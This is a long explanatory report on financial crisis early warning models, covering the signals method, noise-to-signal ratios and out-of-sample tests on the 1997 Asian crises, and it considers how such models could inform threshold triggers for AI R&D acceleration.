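# Financial Crisis Early Warning Models as a Template for AI Acceleration Triggers

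## What is a financial early warning model, and why look to one for AI?

A financial early warning model is a statistical method that uses regularly published economic figures to judge whether a country faces a raised risk of a financial crisis over the next year or two. Economists at central banks and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) have built and tested such models since the 1990s. People who work on AI policy now face a similar design problem. Leading AI companies use AI systems to help develop better ones, and governments may want a warning if this starts to accelerate AI progress beyond their ability to respond. The financial models are worth studying because economists have checked them against real crises and published the failures as well as the successes.

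### Currency crises and banking crises

In a currency crisis, investors rush to sell a country's money. Glick and Hutchison (2011), in *Currency Crises*, define it as a speculative attack that either makes the currency drop sharply or forces the authorities to defend it by selling foreign currency reserves and raising interest rates. Culiuc and Park (2025), in *Currency Crises in the Post-Bretton Woods Era*, describe damage that can spread well beyond the exchange rate, including bankrupt banks and governments, civil unrest and long recessions. In Argentina the poverty rate rose from 31 to 44 percent between 2001 and 2002. Culiuc and Park count 131 large depreciations worldwide over the last decade. Not all of those involved panic, but researchers commonly use "large depreciation" and "currency crisis" interchangeably.

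A banking crisis is a breakdown of a country's banking system, as opposed to the failure of one bank. *Systemic Banking Crises Database* (Laeven and Valencia, 2026) identifies crises by serious distress, such as bank runs and heavy losses, together with serious government intervention. Intervention normally qualifies if the government used at least three of six measures, among them nationalising banks, freezing deposits and lending to banks on a large scale. The thresholds for these criteria determine whether some famous episodes count as crises. When Credit Suisse failed in March 2023, the Swiss National Bank injected 168 billion francs, but the database does not list the episode as a crisis. The lending came to 4.5 percent of the banking system's liabilities, under the 5 percent cutoff, and the state spent nothing on restructuring banks.

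By this definition, there were 164 banking crises between 1970 and 2025, including borderline cases. The median crisis cost the government 6.7 percent of a year's GDP in high-income countries and 7.5 percent elsewhere. The median loss of output over the first four years was larger, at about 32 percent of a year's GDP in high-income countries and 11 percent elsewhere. Laeven and Valencia caution that other shocks around the same time account for some of that loss.

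### Why officials wanted a year or two of notice

Interest in formal warnings grew after financial markets failed to anticipate crises in Mexico in 1994 and Thailand in 1997. Berg and Pattillo (2000), in *The Challenges of Predicting Economic Crises*, a pamphlet for general readers, report that currency traders did not raise their expectations of a devaluation in the months before either collapse. The Thai crisis spread across the region, and in 1998 output fell by 15.3 percent in Indonesia, 8 percent in Thailand and 7 percent in Korea. Interest also grew because crises had struck Europe, Latin America, Asia and Russia within a decade, and many seemed to share causes such as unsustainable deficits and overvalued currencies, according to Edison (2000) in *Do Indicators of Financial Crises Work?*, a Federal Reserve study. If so, studying the data systematically might identify the next vulnerable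 country.

A warning is only useful if it leaves time to act. *Improving EWIs for banking crises* (Drehmann and Juselius, 2012) describes the delays bank regulators face. Economic figures come out late, and policymakers tend to watch a trend for a while before responding. Their main tool in a credit boom is the countercyclical capital buffer, extra capital that regulators can require of banks in good times and release in a downturn. Banks have a year to comply with an increase, and the policy also takes time to affect the economy. Together, these delays mean the warning has to come at least one and a half to two years before the crisis.

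A warning can also come too early. Booms are popular while they last, so a regulator who tightens the rules more than about five years before any trouble will face political pressure to loosen them again. Drehmann and Juselius also want warnings to be steady, because an indicator that keeps switching on and off gives officials no clear reason to act or to wait.

### Indicators, thresholds and signals

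Edison describes an early warning system as a precise definition of a crisis plus a mechanism for generating predictions. She and many others started from the mechanism in *Leading Indicators of Currency Crises* (Kaminsky, Lizondo and Reinhart, 1998). An economist picks several indicators, which are regularly measured quantities that tend to behave unusually before a crisis, such as exports or the central bank's reserves. Each indicator has a threshold, and a single observation beyond it counts as a warning, called a signal.

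Officials used thresholds informally long before anyone estimated them statistically. Two customary thresholds are a current account deficit above 5 percent of GDP (roughly, a country spending that much more abroad than it earns there) and reserves too small to pay for three months of imports. Statistical methods let officials choose thresholds from past experience and check how often they would have been right.

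That check needs a deadline, called the signal window, because a crisis will hit most countries eventually and a warning with no time limit could never be wrong. Kaminsky and her co-authors count a signal as correct if a currency crisis follows within 24 months. Reinhart, Goldstein and Kaminsky (2000) point out in *Some Policy Issues Regarding an Early Warning System* that a signal one month before the crisis scores the same as a signal twelve months before. The one-month signal is nearly useless to an official who needs a year to act.

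### The four possible outcomes

Once a threshold and a window are set, every month in every country falls into one of four cells, which *Are Currency Crises Predictable?* (Berg and Pattillo, 1999) labels A to D. A month belongs in A if there was a signal and a crisis followed, B if there was a signal but no crisis, C if a crisis followed without a signal, and D if there was neither.

Suppose an economist follows ten countries for ten years, making 1,200 monthly observations. Two crises occur, and the 24 months before each count as pre-crisis, so 48 of the observations are pre-crisis months.

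| | Crisis within 24 months | No crisis within 24 months | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | A = 36 | B = 144 | 180 |
| No signal | C = 12 | D = 1,008 | 1,020 |
| Total | 48 | 1,152 | 1,200 |

Four measures come out of the table.

| Measure | Meaning | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | Share of pre-crisis months with a signal | A/(A+C) = 36/48 | 75% |
| False alarm rate | Share of calm months with a signal | B/(B+D) = 144/1,152 | 12.5% |
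| Precision | Share of signals followed by a crisis | A/(A+B) = 36/180 | 20% |
| Base rate | Share of all months that are pre-crisis months | (A+C)/(A+B+C+D) = 48/1,200 | 4% |

This imaginary indicator catches three quarters of the pre-crisis months, but four out of five of its signals are false. Calm months outnumber pre-crisis months by 24 to 1, so even a modest false alarm rate produces far more false signals than correct ones. Raising the hit rate barely helps, because even a signal in all 48 pre-crisis months would only bring precision to 25 percent. Precision would be lower if crises were rarer. With one crisis instead of two, and the same hit rate and false alarm rate, it would be about 11 percent.

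The indicator still has some value. The chance of a crisis is 20 percent after a signal, compared with 4 percent in an average month and about 1 percent in a month without a signal. Economists often summarise this with the noise-to-signal ratio, which is the false alarm rate divided by the hit rate. Here the ratio is about 0.17, and anything below 1 means the indicator carries some information.

The share of months a model classifies correctly is a much worse guide. The indicator above gets 87 percent of months right, but a model that never gave a signal would get 96 percent right and miss both crises.

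Cell B can also include warnings that worked, and no formula can separate them from false alarms. Berg and Pattillo observe that governments or their creditors may react to a signal and so avoid the crisis.

### Past crises, new crises and the data available at the time

An economist who knows when past crises happened can nearly always find something that moved beforehand. Kaminsky and her co-authors considered 15 indicators, and when Berg and Pattillo re-estimated the model on 23 countries from 1970 to April 1995, they had at most 70 crises to fit it to. With so many indicators and so few crises, some indicators will line up with past crises by luck. Economists call a model's performance on the data used to build it "in-sample". An out-of-sample test is harder because it uses events that played no part in choosing or fitting the model.

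A model can fit past crises and fail on later ones partly because of chance, but also because crises change. Before the Asian crises of 1997, the affected countries had sound government budgets and moderate or low inflation, so a model based on reckless government spending would have detected few warning signs. The problems were more in weak banks and heavily indebted companies, for which comparable figures were hard to get.

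Berg and Pattillo therefore asked how well three models that economists had proposed before 1997 would have prepared someone using them in late 1996 for what came next. A fair answer can rely only on what that person could have known at the time. An economist setting thresholds in April 1997, just before the Thai crisis, could use indicator readings only up to April 1995, because the 24-month window was still open for any later month and nobody could yet tell whether a signal in that month was right or wrong.

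Statistical offices publish a first estimate of GDP and then revise it, sometimes years later. Real-time data are the figures that were available on the date of the decision, before those revisions. Even a test on entirely new crises can overstate a model's accuracy if the economist uses revised figures that no official had at the time.

### From financial crises to AI

AI research and development (R&D) is the work of improving AI systems. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides it into coming up with ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. AI R&D automation is the use of AI systems to do this work. It ranges from a researcher asking a model for hypotheses to teams of AI agents handling the whole process. AI acceleration is a rise in the rate of AI progress caused by this automation.

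Some definitions don't separate automation from acceleration. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on a July 2025 expert workshop, counts any use of AI that accelerates AI R&D as automation. It is better to separate the two when designing warnings, because automation can grow without much acceleration. AI systems might write most of a company's code while the supply of computing power for experiments, or the difficulty of fitting the new tools into existing work, still limits progress.

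People worry most about compounding acceleration, in which AI systems find improvements that make AI systems more capable, and those systems find further improvements. The workshop's participants disagreed widely about how likely this is, but broadly agreed that it is possible and calls for preparation now. Faster progress would give companies and governments less time to notice and respond to dangerous capabilities, and greater automation could leave human researchers understanding less of what they are building. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, wants AI companies to publish information on trends in automation. It also wants Congress to give the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation at least $84 million a year, as part of improving the government's ability to understand and respond to automated AI R&D.

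Such information can feed a dashboard or a trigger. A dashboard shows a set of indicators together for people to interpret, with no automatic consequence. A trigger is a threshold, fixed in advance, that obliges someone to act when it is crossed. AI so far has something closer to a dashboard. For example, Anthropic has reported measures of its staff's productivity, of AI's role in development and of its own ability to oversee AI agents. But *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) points out that the company has not proposed levels at which those measures would trigger limits, and that it is hard to know what level would indicate excessive risk.

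Financial regulators have to decide whether to act before they know if a crisis is coming. In the simple model that Drehmann and Juselius use, regulating when no crisis is coming imposes a cost for no benefit, while failing to regulate before a crisis leaves the economy to bear its full cost. Acting in time reduces the damage but doesn't prevent all of it. A government considering restrictions on automated AI research would face the same kind of choice, with noisy evidence about an event that may be rare or may never come. Restrictions would delay useful technology, but if the government waited, it could recognize the danger too late.

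The parallel is limited because no runaway AI acceleration has ever happened, while economists have dozens of currency crises and more than a hundred banking crises to learn from. For AI, A and C in the four-outcome table would both be zero. The hit rate would be undefined (zero divided by zero), and precision would be zero for any indicator that had ever given a signal, however good it was. Only the false alarm rate looks measurable, and even that requires agreement that the months so far were calm. The most recent months can't be classified yet because their signal windows are still open, which is also why the economist of April 1997 had to stop at April 1995.

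## How does the noise-to-signal method turn an indicator into a warning?

In 1998, Kaminsky and colleagues published a model that rates each economic indicator by how it behaved before past currency crises. They first dated those crises, then chose for each indicator the threshold that would have given the fewest false signals per correct one.

### Dating the crises

To date speculative attacks, the model combines the fall in the exchange rate and the loss of reserves in a monthly index of pressure:

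pressure = %Δe − (σₑ/σᵣ) × %Δr

Here e is the local price of a dollar or a German mark, so it rises when the local currency weakens, and r is the central bank's foreign reserves. The σ terms are the standard deviations of the two monthly changes, which measure how much each normally varies. Their ratio gives both parts of the index the same volatility, so the more volatile series doesn't dominate. A month counts as a crisis if the index is more than three standard deviations above its average for that country.

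Suppose monthly changes in the exchange rate have a standard deviation of 2 percent, and monthly changes in reserves have a standard deviation of 8 percent. The weight on reserves is 2/8, or 0.25. In a month when the dollar becomes 5 percent more expensive and reserves fall by 20 percent, the index is 5 + 0.25 × 20 = 10. If the index has an average of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 2.8, the cutoff is 0.2 + 3 × 2.8 = 8.6, so the month counts as a crisis. Neither the depreciation nor the loss of reserves would have reached the cutoff alone.

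Some studies of rich countries also include interest rates in the index. The 1998 model leaves them out because, as Edison explains, developing countries lacked consistent figures. During hyperinflation, a few months of enormous devaluations would raise a country's cutoff so far that the index would miss serious crises in normal times. The model therefore calculates a separate index for months when inflation over the previous half-year exceeded 150 percent.

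The three-standard-deviation rule is a convention. Edison used 2.5 when she rebuilt the model, because that brought her dates closer to the original ones, and she still found 70 crises where the first study had 72. More awkwardly, she found that new data can erase old crises. The rule identified five crises in Malaysia in data up to April 1995. When she added the years to 1999, the upheaval of 1997 raised the average and the standard deviation so much that only the 1997 crisis still passed the threshold. If an indicator had correctly signalled the earlier five, those signals would now count as false alarms.

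### Choosing the indicators

Kaminsky and her co-authors chose 15 indicators because economic theory linked them to crises and most countries published them monthly. They decided in advance whether a rise or a fall in each one would be a sign of danger.

| Indicator | Reading that counts as a warning |
|---|---|
| Real exchange rate (adjusted for price differences between countries), compared with its trend | Currency overvalued |
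| Exports | Falling |
| Imports | Rising fast |
| Terms of trade (export prices relative to import prices) | Falling |
| Foreign reserves | Falling |
| M2 (cash and most bank deposits) relative to reserves | Rising |
| Gap between domestic and foreign real interest rates | High |
| Output | Falling |
| Stock prices | Falling |
| M2 multiplier (M2 relative to the money the central bank has issued) | Rising |
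| Domestic credit relative to GDP | Rising |
| Real interest rate on deposits | High |
| Lending rate relative to deposit rate | High |
| Excess M1 (cash and checking balances beyond what the economy seems to need) | High |
| Bank deposits | Falling |

Most indicators enter the model as a percentage change from the same month a year earlier, which removes seasonal swings and makes large and small economies comparable. The interest rates, the real exchange rate and excess M1 enter as a level or a distance from trend, because that is more informative for them.

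The theoretical reasons to expect a rise or a fall before a crisis are stronger for some indicators than for others. The gap between banks' lending and deposit rates, for example, might widen because loans are going bad, or narrow because banks raise deposit rates to stop customers from moving money abroad. A threshold on one side is poorly suited to an indicator that could plausibly move either way.

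### Deciding which signals were right

The 24-month window is the same for every indicator, and Edison calls its length somewhat arbitrary. All months outside the window count as calm, including those just after a crisis. Many indicators are still at extreme values then because economies take time to recover, so their signals count as false alarms.

Banking crises needed a different window. *Currency and Banking Crises* (Kaminsky, 2000) dates the start of a banking crisis to a bank run or to the closure, merger or rescue of an important bank. People often don't recognise such an event as the start of a systemic crisis, and the worst comes later. The paper therefore uses a window that runs from 12 months before the start date to 12 months after it. This is reasonable for studying how crises unfold, but it makes the results look better than they would to a regulator, because some of the signals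 counted as correct came after the first bank had already failed.

### Searching for the threshold

The same change in an indicator can be alarming in one country and routine in another. Kaminsky gives the example of a 30 percent fall in stock prices over a year, which may be normal in an emerging economy with a small stock market but could mean a burst bubble in an industrial one. The model therefore sets thresholds as percentiles of each country's own history. If the threshold for reserves is the 10th percentile, the model issues a signal whenever a country's reserves are shrinking faster than in 90 percent of the months in its record. In Edison's data, that threshold was a yearly loss of 9.2 percent in Thailand, 22.2 percent in Korea and 49.5 percent in Mexico.

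The percentile itself is the same for all countries, and the model finds it by trial. An economist tries a range of percentiles, counts the four outcomes for each across the whole sample, and keeps the one with the lowest noise-to-signal ratio:

noise-to-signal ratio = [B/(B+D)] / [A/(A+C)]

The imaginary indicator in the earlier example, which included 48 pre-crisis months, gave signals in 15 percent of all months. Suppose the economist also tries a looser threshold and a stricter one.

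| Share of months with a signal | Correct signals (A) | False signals (B) | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Ratio | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40 | 200 | 83% | 17.4% | 0.21 | 17% |
| 15% | 36 | 144 | 75% | 12.5% | 0.17 | 20% |
| 10% | 30 | 90 | 62.5% | 7.8% | 0.125 | 25% |

The search would choose 10 percent, even though that threshold misses 18 pre-crisis months and the loosest one misses only 8. The numbers of pre-crisis and calm months don't depend on the threshold, so the ratio is lowest wherever B/A is lowest, which is how Berg and Pattillo state the rule. Precision is highest there too, so the method picks the threshold whose signals are most often right. This is a fault if missing a crisis does much more harm than a false alarm. Edison searched thresholds from 10 to 20 percent of months, and for nine of 14 indicators the search chose 10, the strictest she allowed.

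Strict thresholds also limit the hit rate. Edison describes a country with 300 months of data and four crises, where 96 of the months count as pre-crisis. A 10 percent threshold produces only 30 signals, so even if every one is correct, the hit rate can't exceed 31 percent. In practice, hit rates were lower. The real exchange rate, the best indicator in Kaminsky's study, gave a signal in 27 percent of the months before currency crises and 4 percent of calm months. For exports, the figures were 16 percent and 7 percent.

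These studies therefore often report a more flattering measure, the share of crises "called", meaning those with at least one signal in the window. This measure is easy to score well on, because an indicator that signaled at random in 10 percent of months would have a 92 percent chance of signaling at least once in any 24-month window. Real signals come in clusters, which lowers that figure, but not always by much. In a later study of 87 currency crises, the gap between domestic and foreign interest rates called 86 percent of them, yet its noise-to-signal ratio was 1.00, which means its signals carried no information.

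### Combining the indicators

Crises rarely followed a single problem. Kaminsky counted how many indicators had given a signal in the current month or the previous eight, and found an average of 5.6 before currency crises and 3.3 in calm times. A simple count treats all indicators as equally reliable, however. Her preferred composite gives each signal a weight equal to the inverse of its indicator's noise-to-signal ratio:

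composite = S₁/ω₁ + S₂/ω₂ + … + Sₙ/ωₙ

Each S is 1 if that indicator is signaling and 0 if it isn't, and each ω is the indicator's ratio. With Kaminsky's rounded figures for currency crises, a signal from the real exchange rate (ratio 0.2) adds 5 points, one from exports (0.4) adds 2.5, and one from domestic credit (0.6) adds about 1.7. Indicators with ratios of 1 or more are left out.

The composite has no meaning on its own, so Kaminsky converts it into a probability. She takes all the past months in which the composite fell within a certain range and calculates what share of them were in a crisis window, the two years before a currency crisis. If the three indicators above all signaled, the composite would be 9.2, and 65 percent of the months with a value between 9 and 12 were in a crisis window. If only exports signaled, the composite would be 2.5 and the probability 18 percent, which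 is below the 29 percent average for all months.

The probabilities rise from 10 percent when the composite is below 1 to 96 percent when it is above 15. For banking crises, they range only from 3 to 37 percent. The 96 percent figure may be unreliable, because Edison followed the same procedure with 28 countries instead of 20 and her highest probability was 50 percent.

Kaminsky tested the composite against a naive forecast that always gives the average probability, 29 percent for currency crises. The test squares the gap between each forecast and the outcome, so confident mistakes are penalized most. On the data used to build it, the weighted composite beat the naive forecast and the three other composites she tried, but the gain was modest. It scored the same as a forecaster who said 34 percent in every month before a crisis and 23 percent in every calm month. The average number of signals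 rose only slightly over the 24 months before a crisis, so a high reading was better evidence that a country was in trouble than that a crisis was close.

### Results for 87 currency crises and 29 banking crises

*Early Warning System* (Reinhart, Goldstein and Kaminsky, 2000) applied the method to 25 countries, five more than the original study. Its results for the 15 monthly indicators are listed below, ranked by how well each predicted currency crises.

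| Indicator | Currency crises: ratio | Currency crises: precision | Banking crises: ratio | Banking crises: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real exchange rate | 0.22 | 62% | 0.35 | 24% |
| Stock prices | 0.46 | 48% | 0.46 | 23% |
| Exports | 0.51 | 42% | 0.68 | 14% |
| M2/reserves | 0.51 | 42% | 0.84 | 11% |
| Output | 0.57 | 43% | 0.54 | 17% |
| Excess M1 | 0.57 | 40% | 0.88 | 11% |
| Reserves | 0.58 | 39% | 0.92 | 11% |
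| M2 multiplier | 0.59 | 39% | 0.46 | 18% |
| Domestic credit/GDP | 0.68 | 36% | 0.89 | 11% |
| Terms of trade | 0.74 | 35% | 1.01 | 12% |
| Real interest rate | 0.77 | 32% | 0.68 | 17% |
| Imports | 0.87 | 30% | 1.75 | 6% |
| Interest rate gap | 1.00 | 26% | 0.73 | 16% |
| Lending/deposit rate | 1.32 | 24% | 1.48 | 8% |
| Bank deposits | 1.32 | 22% | 0.73 | 13% |

The real exchange rate ranks first for both currency and banking crises. Imports rank low for banking crises. Fast import growth was less common before them than in calm times, so a signal from imports should have been mildly reassuring. The rankings in between depend more on the type of crisis. M2 relative to reserves, which compares the money that could leave the country with what the central bank has to meet the demand, helped with currency crises but hardly with banking ones. The M2 multiplier and real interest rates did better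 for banking crises. Both tend to rise when a government deregulates its financial system, which often happened before banks got into trouble.

The ranking barely changed when Reinhart and her co-authors added the five countries, and they expect the indicators to do about as well in countries outside the sample. The stable ranking is weak evidence for this, because 20 of the 25 countries were the same as before. Other economists had trouble reproducing the numbers. Edison agreed on the three best indicators for currency crises, but her ratio for the M2 multiplier was 0.89, compared with 0.61 in the 1998 study. She suggests that revisions to the published data and different treatment of missing months may explain such gaps. Berg and Pattillo got 1.59 for stock prices, compared with 0.47 in the original, and found only eight of the 15 indicators informative. The real exchange rate ranked first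 in every version, at between 0.19 and 0.26 for currency crises, but most of the other rankings are less secure.

### Why banking crises were harder to call

Reinhart and colleagues offer two explanations. Banking crises were much rarer in their sample, which left less chance to find a recurring pattern, and they were harder to date. A currency crisis shows up in exchange rates and reserves, but someone has to judge when trouble at several banks becomes a crisis. If the date is wrong, correct signals can fall outside the window.

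National statistics are also a poor guide to the condition of individual banks. The three economists cite a study by Rojas-Suarez that applied the signals method to bank-level data from Colombia, Mexico and Venezuela. The difference between a bank's lending and deposit rates had a noise-to-signal ratio of 0.28, although the national version of this indicator was useless. Weak banks apparently differ from their competitors in ways that national averages hide. By contrast, the ratio of capital to risk-weighted assets, a standard regulatory measure of a bank's strength, had a noise-to-signal ratio of 2.86 and flagged only 7 percent of the cases.

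The indicators were only slightly worse for banking crises than for currency crises. The average noise-to-signal ratio in the table is 0.83 for banking crises and 0.71 for currency crises, and five of the 15 indicators had a better ratio for banking crises. Precision, the share of signals that were right, fell much further, mostly because banking crises had a lower base rate. Stock prices had a ratio of 0.46 for both, yet 48 percent of their signals were right for currency crises and only 23 percent for banking crises.

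### From the ratio to the chance of a crisis

The connection is easiest to see in odds, meaning the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. A 20 percent chance, for instance, is odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. In the four-outcome table, the odds of a crisis after a signal are A/B, and the base-rate odds are (A+C)/(B+D). Dividing the base-rate odds by the noise-to-signal ratio gives

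(A+C)/(B+D) × [A/(A+C)] / [B/(B+D)] = A/B

because A+C and B+D cancel. So

odds of a crisis after a signal = base-rate odds / noise-to-signal ratio

A signal from an indicator with a noise-to-signal ratio of 0.5 doubles the odds of a crisis, and one with a ratio of 0.2 multiplies them by five, whatever the odds were before.

The formula reproduces the published result in the table for the real exchange rate and banking crises. The base rate was about 10 percent, which is odds of 0.1/0.9, or 0.111. Dividing by the noise-to-signal ratio of 0.35 gives odds of 0.317, and converting back to a probability (0.317/1.317) gives 24 percent.

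It can also separate the two reasons the indicator's precision drops from 62 percent for currency crises to 24 percent for banking crises. If the noise-to-signal ratio had worsened from 0.22 to 0.35 but the base rate had stayed at the 27 percent for currency crises, precision would have been 51 percent. It falls the rest of the way, from 51 to 24 percent, because banking crises are rarer. Reinhart and her co-authors compare how many percentage points each signal adds to the probability of a crisis, and that number shrinks with the base rate even if the indicator is equally good. Some of their evidence that banking crises are hard to predict therefore shows only that these crises were uncommon.

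The effect is much stronger for rarer events. With a base rate of 1 percent, the starting odds are 0.0101. Dividing by 0.35 gives 0.029, or a probability of about 3 percent. With the same hit rate and false alarm rate, the indicator would produce about 35 false signals for every correct one.

| Noise-to-signal ratio | Precision at a 29% base rate | Precision at a 10% base rate | Precision at a 1% base rate |
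|---|---|---|---|
| 0.46 (stock prices) | 47% | 19% | 2% |
| 0.35 (real exchange rate, banking) | 54% | 24% | 3% |
| 0.22 (real exchange rate, currency) | 65% | 34% | 4% |
| 0.10 (better than any indicator above) | 80% | 53% | 9% |

These base rates count pre-crisis months, so they make crises look more frequent than they are. With a 24-month window, 29 percent corresponds to roughly one crisis per country every seven years, 10 percent to one every 20 years, and 1 percent to one every 200 years. The first two are probably too high for the world as a whole, because these studies usually included only countries that had suffered at least one crisis. Edison thinks this bias is small in a large and varied sample, but it still matters when applying the published precision to a country with fewer past crises.

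An indicator would need a noise-to-signal ratio of about 0.01 for half its signals to be right at a 1 percent base rate. Combining indicators helps somewhat. If the real exchange rate and stock prices gave independent evidence about banking crises, a signal from both would divide the base-rate odds by 0.35 and then by 0.46. The probability of a crisis would rise to 41 percent at a 10 percent base rate, but only to 6 percent at a 1 percent base rate. Economic indicators are usually less independent than this calculation assumes. When a central bank loses reserves, for example, the reserves indicator and the ratio of M2 to reserves can both give a signal, and the composite counts the same loss twice.

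## How did the models do on crises they had not seen?

Much of the early evidence for these models came from the same crises that economists had used to build them. Berg and Pattillo ran a harder test by trying three models on the Asian crises of 1997. Two did no better than guessing. The third, the signals model of Kaminsky and her co-authors, did better, but it gave no alarm in most of the months before the crises, and most of its alarms were false.

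### Three models in late 1996

Berg and Pattillo reproduced each model's original results as closely as they could. They then re-estimated the model on data from before the crises and made forecasts for 23 emerging economies.

Alongside the signals model, they tested one that Jeffrey Frankel and Andrew Rose had published in 1996. It uses a probit regression, which estimates how several factors together change the probability of an event. It uses annual data because some of its inputs, such as the short-term share of a country's foreign debt, aren't available monthly. It defines a crisis as a year in which a currency depreciates by at least 25 percent and by at least 10 percentage points more than in the year before.

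Also in 1996, Jeffrey Sachs, Aaron Tornell and Andrés Velasco asked the narrower question of why some emerging economies suffered much worse attacks on their currencies than others after Mexico's devaluation in December 1994. They concluded that investors punished countries with overvalued currencies or lending booms, but only where reserves were low and the economy was otherwise weak. Their model predicts how badly a country will suffer if a panic starts, but not when one will start.

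### 460 forecasts from the signals model

From May 1995 to December 1996 the signals model produced 460 estimates of the probability of a crisis, one a month for each country. Berg and Pattillo counted an estimate as an alarm if it was above 25 percent, then repeated the count with a cutoff of 50 percent.

| | 25% cutoff: crisis within 24 months | 25% cutoff: no crisis | 50% cutoff: crisis within 24 months | 50% cutoff: no crisis |
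|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | A = 31 | B = 52 | A = 5 | B = 1 |
| No alarm | C = 91 | D = 286 | C = 117 | D = 337 |

At the 25 percent cutoff, the model raised an alarm in a quarter of the pre-crisis months. A crisis followed 37 percent of its alarms and 24 percent of the months without an alarm, so the absence of an alarm gave officials little reassurance.

The same measures for the 1970–95 data, on which Berg and Pattillo had fitted the model, show how much it lost on new crises.

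| Measure | Old crises, 25% cutoff | New crises, 25% cutoff | New crises, 50% cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 41% | 25% | 4% |
| False alarm rate | 15% | 15% | 0.3% |
| Precision | 37% | 37% | 83% |
| Chance of a crisis after no alarm | 13% | 24% | 26% |
| Base rate | 18% | 27% | 27% |
| Noise-to-signal ratio | 0.37 | 0.61 | 0.07 |

The model did worse on new crises than on old ones, even though its precision was 37 percent in both periods. Crises were more common in the later period, and that alone should have raised precision to about 50 percent. An alarm multiplied the odds of a crisis by 2.7 in the old data but by only about 1.7 in the new.

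The 50 percent cutoff would have been nearly useless despite its excellent noise-to-signal ratio. It produced six alarms in 460 months and missed 117 of the 122 pre-crisis months.

The signals model beat chance at the 25 percent cutoff. According to a standard statistical test, alarms that carried no information would produce a result this far from chance only about once in 70 tries. That probably overstates the evidence, because the test treats every month as independent, while in fact a country's readings change slowly and a small number of crises produced all 122 pre-crisis months.

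Berg and Pattillo also tried adding the current account balance relative to GDP and the level of M2 relative to reserves, both of which economists already considered important before 1997. The original model used only the growth of M2 relative to reserves. With the additions, the hit rate rose from 25 to 32 percent, and the share of false alarms fell from 63 to 60 percent. At the 50 percent cutoff, the expanded model gave no alarms.

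### Did the models pick the right countries?

A model could be wrong about timing and still identify the countries most at risk. To test this, Berg and Pattillo ranked the countries by forecast and by how badly the 1997 crisis hit them. The correlation between the two rankings would be 1 for a perfect forecast and about 0 for random guessing.

| Model | Rank correlation | Share of variation explained |
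|---|---|---|
| Signals model | 0.54 | 28% |
| Signals model with two added indicators | 0.60 | 36% |
| Frankel and Rose | 0.33 | 11% |
| Sachs, Tornell and Velasco | 0.11 | 1% |
| Sachs, Tornell and Velasco, best variant | 0.23 | 5% |

Only the signals model's correlations were statistically significant. For the Frankel–Rose model, Berg and Pattillo had data on just 13 of the 23 countries. The Asian devaluations came so late in 1997 that none met that model's annual definition of a crisis, so Berg and Pattillo could not calculate a hit rate and could test only the ranking.

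Even the signals model's ranking contained two very large errors. The nine countries that 1997 hit hardest were:

| Country | Actual rank | Rank forecast by the signals model |
|---|---|---|
| Thailand | 1 | 16 |
| Korea | 2 | 4 |
| Indonesia | 3 | 18 |
| Malaysia | 4 | 8 |
| Zimbabwe | 5 | 3 |
| Taiwan | 6 | 5 |
| Colombia | 7 | 9 |
| Philippines | 8 | 1 |
| Brazil | 9 | 2 |

Thailand ranked 16th on the forecast list. The estimated risk for Thailand and Indonesia stayed below 17 percent throughout 1996, similar to the estimates for Argentina and Mexico, which escaped a crisis. The estimates for Brazil and the Philippines were above 30 percent all year, while Korea's was above that level only in the first half.

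Other forecasters did not clearly do better. The rating agency Moody's gave Thailand a negative outlook in February 1997 and didn't downgrade the other Asian crisis countries until mid-1997 or later. Still, Berg and Pattillo caution that a model that does better than guessing may be no better than a well-informed analyst.

### Edison's expanded version

Edison also set her thresholds on data up to April 1995, but she used 28 countries and added seven indicators, including oil prices, US interest rates and short-term foreign debt relative to reserves. For December 1996, her model estimated a 32 percent risk of crisis in Thailand and Malaysia and a 25 percent risk in Korea. The estimate for Thailand was about twice that from Berg and Pattillo's version of the same method.

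The monthly signals followed a different pattern in each country. In Thailand, the number of indicators giving a signal rose from three in December 1996 to six in May and June 1997, just before the July devaluation. In Korea, the number fell from six in February 1997, which corresponds to a risk of about 50 percent, to two from June to August, which corresponds to 17 percent. The Korean crisis came in November. Indonesia had no signals in the 13 months to July 1997.

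Pakistan had the highest reading in December 1996, at about 50 percent, followed by South Africa at 43 percent. Edison considers the top of her list fairly successful because almost all of those countries later had either a crisis in 1997–98 or persistent economic difficulties. That standard is much easier to meet than one requiring a crisis within 24 months. She also chose her indicators after the Asian crises, and Berg and Pattillo point out that most of the interest in short-term debt relative to reserves dates from then.

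### Forecasts recorded in advance

Since 1999, IMF staff have tracked several models by recording their forecasts before the outcomes were known, so hindsight could not influence them. Berg, Borensztein and Pattillo (2005), in *Assessing Early Warning Systems*, describe the results as mixed. One long-horizon model did well compared with guesswork, agency ratings and the risk scores of private analysts. The evidence on a second long-horizon model was unclear. Two short-horizon models from the private sector generally performed poorly.

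Predicting a crisis in the next month is harder than predicting one in the next two years because it is much rarer. Deutsche Bank's "Alarm Clock" model forecast large devaluations one month ahead in 19 emerging economies. Peter Garber, a strategist at the bank, presented its first 20 months of live forecasts at *Anticipating Crises*, an IMF forum in November 2001. The model had predicted 48 devaluations of 10 percent or more, but only six occurred, so at least 42 predictions were false. Devaluations of that size followed only 1.6 percent of the 369 monthly forecasts.

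Garber still considered this reasonably good. The bank had set the alarm level to maximise an investor's profit on past data. For a 10 percent devaluation, that meant getting out once the estimated probability passed about 2.1 percent. By his account, profits on the live forecasts were about as large as on the past data.

In *International Financial Crises* (2003), the US General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits government programmes for Congress, criticised the IMF's models for their high false alarm rate. The IMF replied that GAO had given too much importance to the models, which were one of six components in an assessment that also drew on the knowledge of its country specialists. GAO answered that it had concentrated on the models and the IMF's published economic forecasts because they were the only components mature and quantifiable enough to have a track record.

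### What if officials had used the figures they had at the time?

Berg and Pattillo took the position of an analyst in late 1996, but used figures that statistical offices had since revised. Boonman, Jacobs and colleagues (2017), in *Early Warning Systems for Currency Crises with Real-Time Data*, a study from the Montreal research centre CIRANO, tested how much difference such revisions can make. They fitted their models to data from eight countries in Latin America and Central and Eastern Europe for 1990–2009, then scored the predictions for 2011–14, when six crises occurred.

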